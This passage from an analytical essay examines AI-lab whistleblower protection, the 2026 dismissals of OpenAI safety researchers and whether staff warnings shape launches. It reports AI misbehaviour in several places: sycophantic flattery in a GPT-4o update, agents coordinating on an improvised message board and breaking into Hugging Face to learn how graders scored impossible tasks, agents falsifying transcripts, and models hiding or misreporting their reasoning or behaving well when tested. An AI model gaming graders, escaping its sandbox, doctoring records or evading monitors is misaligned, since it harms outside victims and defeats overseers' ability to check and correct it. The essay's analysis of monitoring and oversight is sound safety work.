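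In the model of the choice to speak, a small chance of winning a legal claim makes little difference. The researcher in that example expected to gain 5 by speaking and to lose 6, because she faced a 10% chance of losing 60 to retaliation. If a successful claim would fully repair the harm, a 6.5% chance of winning reduces her expected loss only to about 5.6 (0.1 × 60 × 0.935), so she still stays silent. Her chance of winning would have to be above one in six for her to expect a net gain from speaking.

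Deterrence could do more. If the prospect of a lawsuit cut the chance of retaliation from 10% to 8%, her expected loss would fall to 4.8 and she would speak, even if she expected never to win a case. Legal protection may therefore work mainly by making managers more cautious, which is a reason to take seriously Gitau and colleagues' proposal for fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue. They point out that a $600,000 payout means little to a company that spends $6 billion a year on stock compensation, since it is only 0.01% of that amount.

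### Secrets and false reports

Employers reasonably worry that a report on a dangerous training plan could reveal confidential information, such as a valuable method or instructions for getting past a model's safeguards. The federal bill limits this risk by protecting only a "lawful act" of providing information and by not covering disclosures to the press. But this limit leaves staff uncertain about what they can disclose. A 2016 federal trade secrets law gives immunity to people who disclose secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Our researcher suspects a danger but not a violation, so she can't be sure the immunity would cover the technical documents a regulator would need to understand her warning.

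Employers can also object that protection invites false reports. Someone who expects to lose her job for poor work might file a safety complaint so that any later dismissal looks like retaliation. Lydia Mechtenberg, Gerd Muehlheusser and Andreas Roider tested this concern in *Whistleblower protection* (2020), a laboratory experiment in which participants played employers, employees and prosecutors. Employers could commit an offence, employees could file true or false reports, and prosecutors decided whether to investigate.

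When employees could easily get protection by claiming to believe that misconduct had occurred, they made more reports, both true and false. The false ones gave prosecutors less reason to investigate, which weakened deterrence. Protection that depended on the facts reduced these problems.

Extra reports can lead to fewer investigations. Suppose a regulator receives 20 true reports and 5 false ones, so 80% are true. Making protection easier to get raises the numbers to 40 true and 40 false, so only half are true. If an investigation is worthwhile only when a report has at least a two-thirds chance of being true, and the regulator can't tell the reports apart, it should investigate all 25 reports before the change and none of the 80 after it. A regulator with enough technical staff to screen reports could avoid this result.

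The experiment used a simplified setting with small stakes, and its participants did not risk their careers or reputations by lying. Its remedy also fits fraud better than AI safety. An investigator can find out whether an accountant forged an invoice, but may never find out whether a training plan was too dangerous. An evaluator who correctly warns of a 10% chance of disaster will see no disaster nine times out of ten, and a law that protected her only when the harm occurred would leave her unprotected in those nine cases.

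## Disputed dismissals and what colleagues learn from them

When a company dismisses an employee, her colleagues have to decide within days whether to keep raising concerns, although a court can take years to decide why she was dismissed. They may know only that she was outspoken and is gone. The dismissal AI safety staff discussed most in 2026 was OpenAI's removal of three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October.

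### What the three were working on

All three wanted to keep a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers or acts, readable so that monitors can check it for signs of misbehaviour. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper urging companies to keep it readable. Wang and leaders from four large developers, including OpenAI, were co-authors.

By the summer of 2026 they feared that new designs would have models reason for longer while writing less down. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Hindustan Times, reports that Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel whose two dozen members included OpenAI's chief scientist. In August Balesni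 and several colleagues wrote a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also says he gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI had authorised the two to talk.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Korbak says he complained internally that METR would get too little access. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property. Wang had signed the July letter calling for a slower pace and coined the word "pacing" for that idea, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

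### The leak inquiry

On 1 September The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's newest model, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks OpenAI told staff it was looking for the source. Its security team questioned several employees and asked Korbak, Balesni and Wang to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators wanted to see his Signal chats with Greenblatt, whom they named as the suspected leaker. The investigators found that some of the three had set messages in their chats with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI called the three into separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

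Greenblatt denies giving The Information anything confidential. METR has since hired him.

The two sides' accounts of the reasons appear in Hindustan Times and KJZZ, and in the posts and company statement that The Indian Express (2026) reproduced:

| Question | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Did they mishandle information? | They never shared confidential information with anyone outside | They broke clear policies on sensitive information, more than once |
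| Was contact with outsiders the reason? | Korbak heard that it was how he communicated with METR, and Balesni that he spoke too much to outside safety groups | The misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator |
| What about Signal? | Disappearing messages are basic security practice | It had not approved Signal, but this was not the only reason |
| What about the executive's email that Wang opened? | She had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it | The access itself was not a problem |
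| Did raising safety concerns play a part? | Yes, and the stated reasons are a pretext | No, and it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns |

Nobody disputes the phone checks, the use of Signal or the simultaneous meetings. The main dispute is whether any of the three gave away something confidential, and whether OpenAI would have dismissed equally careless employees who had caused it less trouble. By the end of October, OpenAI had not said publicly what information it meant. It is also unclear whether the inquiry found the source of the leak. Wang says the email was the reason OpenAI gave her. In its comment on the email, the company made no specific charge against her, although it may have objected to something she did after reading the email.

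OpenAI has a stronger case than its short statements suggest. If a company suspects a leak and finds that an employee has been messaging the suspect on an unapproved channel where messages disappear, it can't clear her even if she is innocent. It might reasonably stop trusting her with its most valuable secrets. But talking to METR's investigators was part of Korbak's job, and Greenblatt was one of them. If disappearing messages are as common in Silicon Valley as Korbak says, finding them on a phone proves very little.

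The dismissals may also have been a mistake rather than a punishment. Balesni half hoped so, and The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes him imagining "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". Both sides could also be partly right, if the three broke a rule that managers would have overlooked in someone quieter. Under some of the whistleblower laws in the previous section, the company would have to prove that it would have dismissed them even if they had not spoken up. Their colleagues have no such procedure, so they have to guess why the three were dismissed.

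### The letter, and what OpenAI did next

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, reproduces its recommendations:

1. OpenAI should keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors and not use the dismissals as an excuse to drop those partnerships.
2. It should preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models.
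3. It should keep supporting open discussion between its own safety researchers and those elsewhere.

They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety groups. An unnamed research leader had already told OpenAI's staff in a memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations. As Mowshowitz points out, OpenAI would have said this whether or not it meant it, so its later actions are better evidence.

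OpenAI did better on the first recommendation than the researchers had feared. Korbak and Balesni had both warned that it might use the dismissals to pull back from METR, but in November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. According to thezvi, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning and set its own priorities within the agreed access. The agreement is some evidence against the theory that OpenAI dismissed Korbak to get rid of METR. It is weaker evidence if political pressure forced OpenAI to sign, which is how ITPro read the announcement.

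OpenAI's actions on the third recommendation look worse. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the terms published by Apollo Research, another of the four. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The rule is clear, which was one of the requests in the letter. But a frightened employee would have to accept that OpenAI will learn of her approach before she has explained what is wrong.

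Evidence that the dismissals have silenced people comes mostly from the three people dismissed. Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. He is well placed to hear this, though he has an interest in repeating it. Mowshowitz noticed that current OpenAI employees had not commented on the case. Fear would explain their silence, but so would an ordinary reluctance to discuss a colleague's dismissal in public.

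Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that twenty House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October, asking him to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information. They also asked what the three dismissed employees had shared and with whom, why that justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns or talking to safety groups. They set a deadline of 13 November. The letter can't compel an answer, but House committees, which Democrats will control from January, can issue subpoenas.

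### Earlier disputes at OpenAI

Many people judged the October dismissals by what they remembered of earlier ones. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had also worked on safety. Woo and Palazzolo (2024), in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, reported that the two were dismissed for allegedly leaking information, but could not establish what they had leaked. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* adds that the dismissals followed an internal investigation.

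Aschenbrenner gave his side two months later, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said the leak was a document about safety preparations that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. He had also sent the board a memo criticising OpenAI's security, and he said the company told him the memo was why it dismissed him instead of giving him a warning. OpenAI denied that the concerns he took to the board had led to his departure.

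Like the 2026 case, Aschenbrenner's involved a safety researcher, an outside contact, an allegation of leaking and a claim of pretext. One difference is that Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him explicitly which action he was fired for. Mowshowitz thinks this made the company look worse. He also thinks the experience may have influenced how OpenAI handled the later case; if so, the company may have learned to say less about its reasons for firing someone.

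Ryan Beiermeister's case involves a different accusation. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* summarises an early 2026 Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dismissed her, a top safety executive, after she opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said it had dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false". The company could hardly publish its evidence without exposing that colleague, so outsiders can't tell whether the complaint was serious or a pretext.

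In each of these cases, the company dismissed someone who had recently raised an objection. This timing is weaker evidence of retaliation than it seems, because a safety researcher who objects to something every week will have objected recently whenever she loses her job, whatever the reason.

### How far one dismissal should change a colleague's mind

A simple calculation shows what a colleague could reasonably conclude from a dismissal. Suppose companies that retaliate dismiss an outspoken employee with probability 0.3 in a given period, while companies that don't retaliate dismiss the same employee with probability 0.05, for ordinary reasons. Before any dismissal, colleagues think there is a 20% chance that their company retaliates, so they would expect 200 out of 1,000 companies like theirs to retaliate.

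1. The 200 retaliating companies dismiss 60 outspoken employees (200 × 0.3), and the 800 others dismiss 40 (800 × 0.05).
2. Of these 100 dismissals, 60 happen at retaliating companies. One dismissal therefore raises colleagues' belief from 20% to 60%.
3. Now suppose retaliating companies withhold their reasons 90% of the time and the others 60% of the time. That makes 54 unexplained dismissals at retaliating companies and 24 at the others.
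4. If the company gives no reasons, the belief rises to 54/78, or about 69%. If it does give reasons, the belief falls to 6/22, or about 27%.

The change is large enough to affect whether the next person speaks up. The researcher described earlier sees a 5% chance that her warning will alter a launch, values that outcome at 100, and would lose 60 from retaliation. If employees who keep quiet face the 0.05 chance of dismissal at either kind of company, speaking up adds 0.25 to her risk of dismissal at a retaliating company and nothing at the other.

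| What she knows | Belief that the company retaliates | Expected loss from speaking | Choice, with an expected gain of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dismissal so far | 20% | 3.0 | Speaks |
| A colleague's dismissal | 60% | 9.0 | Silence |
| A dismissal without reasons | 69% | 10.4 | Silence |
| A dismissal with reasons | 27% | 4.1 | Speaks |

Nobody has threatened her or changed any policy. Even if the company is innocent, it has lost her warning and possibly the warnings of everyone else who reasons as she does.

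An innocent company may say nothing because it wants to protect the privacy of the dismissed person or a witness, or because it worries about a lawsuit. If the case concerns a trade secret, it may be unable to describe the offence without confirming the secret. In the example, 60% of innocent companies stay silent for reasons like these, and colleagues can't distinguish them from companies with something to hide. Even if both kinds of company were equally likely to stay silent, so that silence was not evidence either way, the dismissal alone would leave the belief at 60%.

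The numbers are only illustrative, and colleagues can easily overreact. The three dismissals at OpenAI all came out of one inquiry, so they are closer to a single piece of evidence than to three. Someone who treated them as independent would multiply the odds by six each time and end up 98% sure that the company retaliates.

Colleagues should also count the people who kept their jobs. Suppose a company has 20 equally outspoken employees and dismisses exactly three. If it decides each case independently, the chance of this is about 7.2% at a retaliating company and 6.0% at a non-retaliating one, so a colleague who thought it 20% likely that the company retaliates should raise that only to 23%. This helps OpenAI's case, because other employees had criticised the industry's pace under their own names. It helps less if a retaliating company would make an example of two or three people instead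 of dismissing everyone who complains.

### What could tell the two kinds of company apart

The most useful signals would be hard for a retaliating company to copy. Written reasons for a dismissal are a modest example. All three researchers say that OpenAI never explained in writing what information they had mishandled, and Balesni publicly invited the company to write to them. Privacy is a poor excuse for refusing, since it doesn't stop an employer from telling someone why she lost her own job. Legal caution is a better one, because a written explanation can become evidence in a lawsuit. That also makes it more useful to the dismissed employee. If the letter names a document and a date, she can show that she never had the document, or that a manager had approved sharing it.

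An independent finding could shift colleagues' beliefs much more. Consider a hypothetical outside investigator who would clear 90% of innocent companies and only 10% of retaliating ones. If she clears the company in the example, colleagues' belief that it retaliated falls from 69% back to 20%, where it was before the dismissal. She could read the secret material and the personnel files without publishing them, which would remove most of an innocent company's reasons for silence. Agreeing to the investigation would also be some evidence of innocence, because a retaliating company has more to fear from it. OpenAI says its own investigation was thorough, but colleagues who already doubt the company have no way to check.

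OpenAI could also compare the three cases with those of the other employees it questioned during the leak inquiry, since it announced only three departures. An investigator with the right files could quickly check whether any of those it kept had also used disappearing messages with outsiders. If some had, OpenAI would need to explain why it treated them differently, but if none had, its account would seem much more credible.

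Clear rules on outside contact would help before any dispute begins. In October Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access". Hindustan Times reports that the company told employees to share information with them, apart from certain categories, such as model architectures, that it thought too likely to leak. An Anthropic employee therefore knows that telling METR about a failed test follows her instructions and that describing the architecture breaks them. If Anthropic dismissed her, her colleagues could ask whether she had followed the rule. But Balesni and Korbak's concern was about architectures, and the rule would keep an employee with the same worry from discussing its most important details.

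None of this would restore confidence at once. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI must either show that safety advocacy played no part in the decision or prove over time that critics come to no harm. The second approach works only if some employees keep criticising the company while they still have reason to be afraid.

### What happens to whistleblowers in general

Employees can get better evidence from what happened to whistleblowers elsewhere than from a few famous cases. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17% of them to light, more than the Securities and Exchange Commission or the companies' auditors did. Of the employees whose names were public, 82% said that the company had dismissed them, forced them out or significantly changed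 their duties as a result.

The 82% figure probably overstates the danger of raising a concern. It covers only people whose complaints turned into public scandals, so it leaves out cases where a manager fixed the problem after a quiet conversation. It also rests on the employees' own claims.

Selection of this kind can make retaliation look much more common than it is. Suppose 100 employees raise concerns and 10 of them suffer retaliation. Half of those 10 become publicly known because they sue or talk to reporters, but only 2% of the other 90 do. The public then hears of about seven cases, five of which involved retaliation. Someone who judged the risk from the news would put it at 74% (5 out of 6.8) when it was really 10%.

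Other kinds of selection bias the evidence in the opposite direction. Employees who sign a settlement may have to keep quiet about what happened to them, which hides some of the worst cases. People who expected severe punishment may never have spoken up, so those who did may have been unusually well protected. Nobody knows how far these biases cancel out.

The cases that the AI Whistleblower Initiative writes about have a similar problem. One is that of Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement. This turned out much better than he had reason to expect, because the company backed down over vested equity. But he had support from the press and could afford to refuse. His case shows little about a junior researcher on a visa who signs and never mentions it.

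Dyck and colleagues also found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. Under American law, someone who exposes fraud against the government can receive a share of the money it recovers, which matters most in health care because the government pays many of the bills. Health care may differ in other ways, such as how easily a nurse or clerk can recognise a false bill. Still, the gap suggests that many employees who know about wrongdoing would report it if doing so harmed them less or rewarded them more. A safety researcher who warns of a dangerous model can't usually expect a reward, because there may be no fraud and no money to recover.

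To estimate her own risk, a researcher would need to know what happened to everyone at her company who raised a serious concern, including those who never went public. The company could use its personnel records and reporting channel to work out how many of these people left within two years, and publish that number alongside the figure for similar employees who had raised no concerns. Figures for a small safety team might identify people, so the published figures would have to cover a large part of the company.

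## What model behaviour shows about whether warnings are heard

Personnel records could show what happened to employees who raised concerns, but not whether their concerns were justified. The later behaviour of the company's models can help show whether they were. Managers and staff may disagree about whether managers listen, but if a model breaks into another company's servers, the logs provide evidence that doesn't depend on either side's account.

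To use an incident as evidence, an outsider needs to know who had warned, in what form, what managers decided, what the model then did, and how soon the company told the public. The answers can support quite different explanations:

- Nobody foresaw the problem. The company needed better tests or more people looking, and protecting employees who speak up would have made no difference.
- Someone foresaw it and stayed silent, out of fear or because speaking seemed pointless.
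- Someone warned and managers overruled them. The managers may have judged badly, or they may have made a reasonable bet and lost.

The model's behaviour could be identical in all three cases, so an incident can't by itself show that a company ignores its staff.

### An update that flattered users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

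Before the launch, OpenAI's experts talked to the model in what staff called "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The scored tests looked good, and most signs suggested that the small number of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while but had no pre-launch test for it. OpenAI launched the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

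By OpenAI's own account, managers heard a warning and overruled it. That admission is strong evidence because the company had little to gain from inventing it. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and user trials over the vibe checks (Willison 2025, which quotes the key passages). But the warning was vague, and a manager who hears only that a model feels slightly off can't easily tell a serious fault from a matter of taste.

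The managers had reason to distrust the favourable user trial. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it later thought this reward had probably made the model more agreeable. The trial relied partly on those ratings too. A model trained to win approval will probably do well in a test that measures approval, whether or not its answers are good for people, so the trial was weak evidence against the testers' concerns.

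OpenAI acted quickly once the problem was public. It changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April, began restoring the old version the next day, and published its detailed account on 2 May. It also promised to block future launches on the basis of qualitative signals, even when user trials look good.

### What staff knew before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit security flaws, on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release. Many copies of these models worked as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. OpenAI meant to keep them off the internet and isolated from one another, but they worked together and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

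Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) reported in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* that two employees had emailed top executives months earlier with a general concern that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The New York Times saw the messages. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The two employees said OpenAI added no security measures.

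Staff also saw specific signs of trouble, which OpenAI set out in a technical report on 26 August:

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they decided |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Not stated |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to an ExploitGym test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
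| 5 July | Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | Another alert pointed to unusual activity inside OpenAI's systems | OpenAI stopped the tests and linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack the next day |

The emails fit the third explanation, a warning that managers overruled. The signs in the table are harder to classify because OpenAI's report doesn't say whether anyone on the team in May thought the behaviour was dangerous, or whom they told. They may have kept quiet, failed to see why it mattered, or given a warning that nobody acted on. In June, the people who answered the alert examined the evidence and decided the test could continue, so that failure was one of judgement.

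Information was also lost between responders and their leaders. The responders knew about the message board on 27 June, but when OpenAI repaired the service on 5 and 6 July, the leaders in charge of detecting and handling incidents did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the company cleared the board during the repair and believed it had fixed the problem. Both accounts could be true if the people who cleared the board didn't tell those leaders what they had removed. A warning that passes through several managers can lose its most important part in the same way, without anyone hiding anything.

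Better monitoring might have prevented the attack. OpenAI estimates that the system it now uses to monitor models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This supports the two employees, who had complained specifically about monitoring. But OpenAI expanded that system after learning what to look for. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and the test continued after an alert in June, two weeks before the breach.

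Outsiders should be careful about blaming the on-call staff. Letting the test continue would look much more reasonable if the staff had already seen a hundred similar alerts that all proved harmless than if this was the first. The LessWrong post *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticises the report for not including any employee's reasoning, which might have helped to settle whether their decision was reasonable.

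The emails also need careful interpretation. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), the AI critic Gary Marcus called the affair a greedy company's bad choice and wanted its management replaced. The executives' reply does look bad, but reporters had a reason to look for these emails because an attack had followed. Staff could have sent dozens of others about dangers that never materialised, and those would be much less likely to be reported.

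### How soon the company told the public

OpenAI announced its role quickly, on 21 July, one day after it linked its agents to the attack. But Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company did not learn its agents had broken into Hugging Face until about a week after the event. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that they had already been cancelled.

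An early announcement can show that a company is honest about what it knows, even if its monitoring is poor. But a company with excellent monitoring could discover an incident within an hour and keep it secret.

*OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes evidence later found by an independent researcher that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and tested the site for weaknesses in May. Researchers thought this went beyond what OpenAI's report had described. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the event of 13 May and had privately told Hugging Face about the newly found activity. Reuters added that OpenAI had acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties reported them.

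### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. They received more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' raw reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

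Many of these agents had impossible tasks, which ExploitGym's developers had included by mistake. The agents still tried to get a passing score, and the investigators think they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked. After the attack, OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among them. ExploitGym's developers had already suggested publicly that some tasks might be impossible, but this was far from a warning that agents would attack another company.

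The investigation produced much better evidence about the models than about whether OpenAI had listened to its staff. It focused on 7 to 13 July and excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation and plans to prevent a repeat. The researchers therefore had no mandate to ask who had read the two employees' emails, or why the on-call staff let the test continue.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. The researchers could say whether an important removal had gone unexplained, and they reported none. They also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. They said this had affected some judgement calls during drafting and editing, but they stood by their conclusions. An outside assessor who depends on future invitations therefore faces a milder form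 of the pressure an employee faces when raising concerns with her manager.

Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, so even the logs were not a perfectly neutral record. The changes were minor, but such changes would matter more if future models could make them unnoticed.

### Cases with no public record of a warning

Other developers have had similar incidents. Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. The announcement came up to four months after the break-ins, but the company may not have known about them for most of that time. Frenkel and colleagues report that Google, Meta and Anthropic had all been unaware that their models were attacking outside systems. They also describe about a dozen incidents at OpenAI,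 including attempts to breach US government websites.

These reports don't establish whether any employee had warned about the tests beforehand, so none of the incidents is evidence that managers ignored a warning or that nobody foresaw the failure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta made their disclosures in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. One company's admission may have led the others to search their logs, or made it less embarrassing to publish what they already knew.

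In September 2026, Reuters summarised a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is good evidence that a bad test result can stop a launch at OpenAI, at least when regulators, reporters and Congress are all watching the company. It is weaker evidence about what happens when an employee raises a concern based only on a suspicion and the company is under less scrutiny. It is also unclear from the Reuters account whether any employee had to argue for the delay.

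### A scorecard

With a complete record, an outsider could compare launches that followed an overruled warning with launches that nobody had warned about. Suppose a developer's managers overruled safety staff before six launches, and serious incidents followed three of them. Nobody warned about another 20 launches, and one of those led to an incident. (These numbers are invented.)

The incident rate is 50% after an overruled warning and 5% without one. If the warnings had contained no information and the four incidents had been spread at random over the 26 launches, the chance of at least three following the six disputed launches would have been about 2.8%. The staff therefore seem to have known something that managers should have taken more seriously. At a 50% risk, a delay that would prevent the incident is worthwhile if the incident would do more than twice as much harm as the delay.

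Small changes to the record can weaken this conclusion a great deal:

| Correction to the record | Incidents after overruled warnings | Incidents without a warning | Ratio of the rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 6 (50%) | 1 of 20 (5%) | 10 |
| One "warning" turns out to date from after the incident | 2 of 5 (40%) | 2 of 21 (10%) | about 4 |
| Managers overruled 24 more warnings, and no incident followed | 3 of 30 (10%) | 1 of 20 (5%) | 2 |
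| The company missed or concealed four incidents that nobody had warned about | 3 of 6 (50%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | 2 |

If the warnings contained no information, a split at least this uneven would occur 2.8% of the time, but the numbers are so small that reclassifying a single warning raises this to about 15%. The third row matters most for the emails at OpenAI, since overruled warnings usually become public only when something goes wrong. Undisclosed incidents can distort the comparison in either direction. A warning may lead people to watch a launch more closely and find problems they would otherwise have missed, but a company also has more reason to hide an incident if an employee had predicted it.

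The scorecard also leaves out harm the company averted. Suppose managers accepted ten other warnings and delayed those launches, and nothing went wrong. They may have prevented several disasters or wasted ten months, and the absence of incidents doesn't show which. A company that accepts most warnings could have the same six overruled cases as one that accepts none.

Staff may warn most often about the most capable models, which are more likely to cause incidents anyway. The warnings would still predict incidents, but perhaps no better than assuming that more capable models are riskier.

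### Predictions written in advance

A developer could make this record much more reliable by asking safety staff to write down dated predictions before each launch or large test. A prediction should name an event that anyone could recognise later, a deadline, and a probability. For example, an evaluator might write that if the tests run without live monitoring, there is a 30% chance that an agent will reach the internet without permission within 90 days. The manager who decides to go ahead would record his own probability and reasons. Someone outside the management chain, such as a board committee, would keep a copy that neither the evaluator nor the manager could change.

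Staff could also seal a prediction so that managers would not see it unless the event happened. After an incident, the file would help to separate the three explanations. If no prediction gave the event much chance, probably nobody foresaw it. A sealed prediction would show that someone foresaw it but did not want managers to know, and an open one would show that managers had been told. (A committee could hardly leave a prediction of mass casualties sealed, so it would need the right to read the file and act without revealing the writer's name.)

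The file would also preserve the warnings that came to nothing, which would allow the company to check whose judgement was better. One common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the evaluator puts the risk at 30%, her manager puts it at 5%, and the true figure is 30%:

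| Outcome | Evaluator's score | Manager's score |
|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| It doesn't happen | 0.09 | 0.0025 |
| Long-run average | 0.21 | 0.27 |

The manager gets the better score 70% of the time, although the evaluator is exactly right. Only a long series of predictions would show that the evaluator is more accurate, and nobody can wait for enough catastrophes to test predictions of them. Staff should therefore mostly predict events that happen fairly often, such as unauthorised internet access, which OpenAI's agents had achieved several times before the Hugging Face attack.

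Accepted warnings would still be hard to score, because if the manager adds live monitoring, the condition in the evaluator's prediction no longer holds and nobody learns what would have happened without it. Company lawyers might also object to keeping a file of written warnings that a court could later demand. That legal risk is a drawback for the company, but it is also one reason to expect managers to take the predictions seriously.

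### When a good test result means less

Staff need evidence to make specific warnings, and that evidence is weaker if models behave differently when tested. Suppose a team thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is unsafe. Its test catches 80% of unsafe models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If the model passes, the chance that it is unsafe falls to about 9%. If half of the unsafe models the test would have caught recognise the test and behave well, it catches only 40% of unsafe models, and a model that passes still has about a 22% chance of being unsafe.

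A failed test also becomes less persuasive, because the chance that a model that fails is unsafe drops from 77% to 63%. An evaluator who still distrusts a model after it passes may have little evidence beyond a feeling that something is wrong, which is roughly what the GPT-4o testers had. Managers who want to launch can point to the good result, and they may sincerely believe it.

Reading a model's chain of thought can help if it reflects what the model is doing. OpenAI's technical report describes the models in the Hugging Face attack as "highly explicit" in their reasoning about attempts to deceive the automated graders. It found little evidence that they had tried to thwart human reviewers. OpenAI's plan to prevent another attack relies heavily on monitoring such reasoning. If Astra reveals less of its thinking than earlier models, as The Information reported, monitoring would give staff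 less evidence to show a sceptical manager. OpenAI also dismissed three researchers who wanted to keep reasoning readable, which may have left it with fewer people to make that case. Two of the three had worked on investigating the attack, according to KJZZ.

The quantity of text is another obstacle. The METR and Redwood researchers had over a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they called "often-unreliable". A reader in a LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* quotes their footnote about an analysis that did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The researchers had no specific evidence that the analysing agent had done this on purpose, but an employee who relies on such a summary may never learn that there is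 anything to report.

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, cited more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with debates at OpenAI and Anthropic. They said that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. According to the sources, the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives would put profits first, or thought that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

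An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might hold back even to its own disadvantage, and pointed out that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. The spokesperson added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

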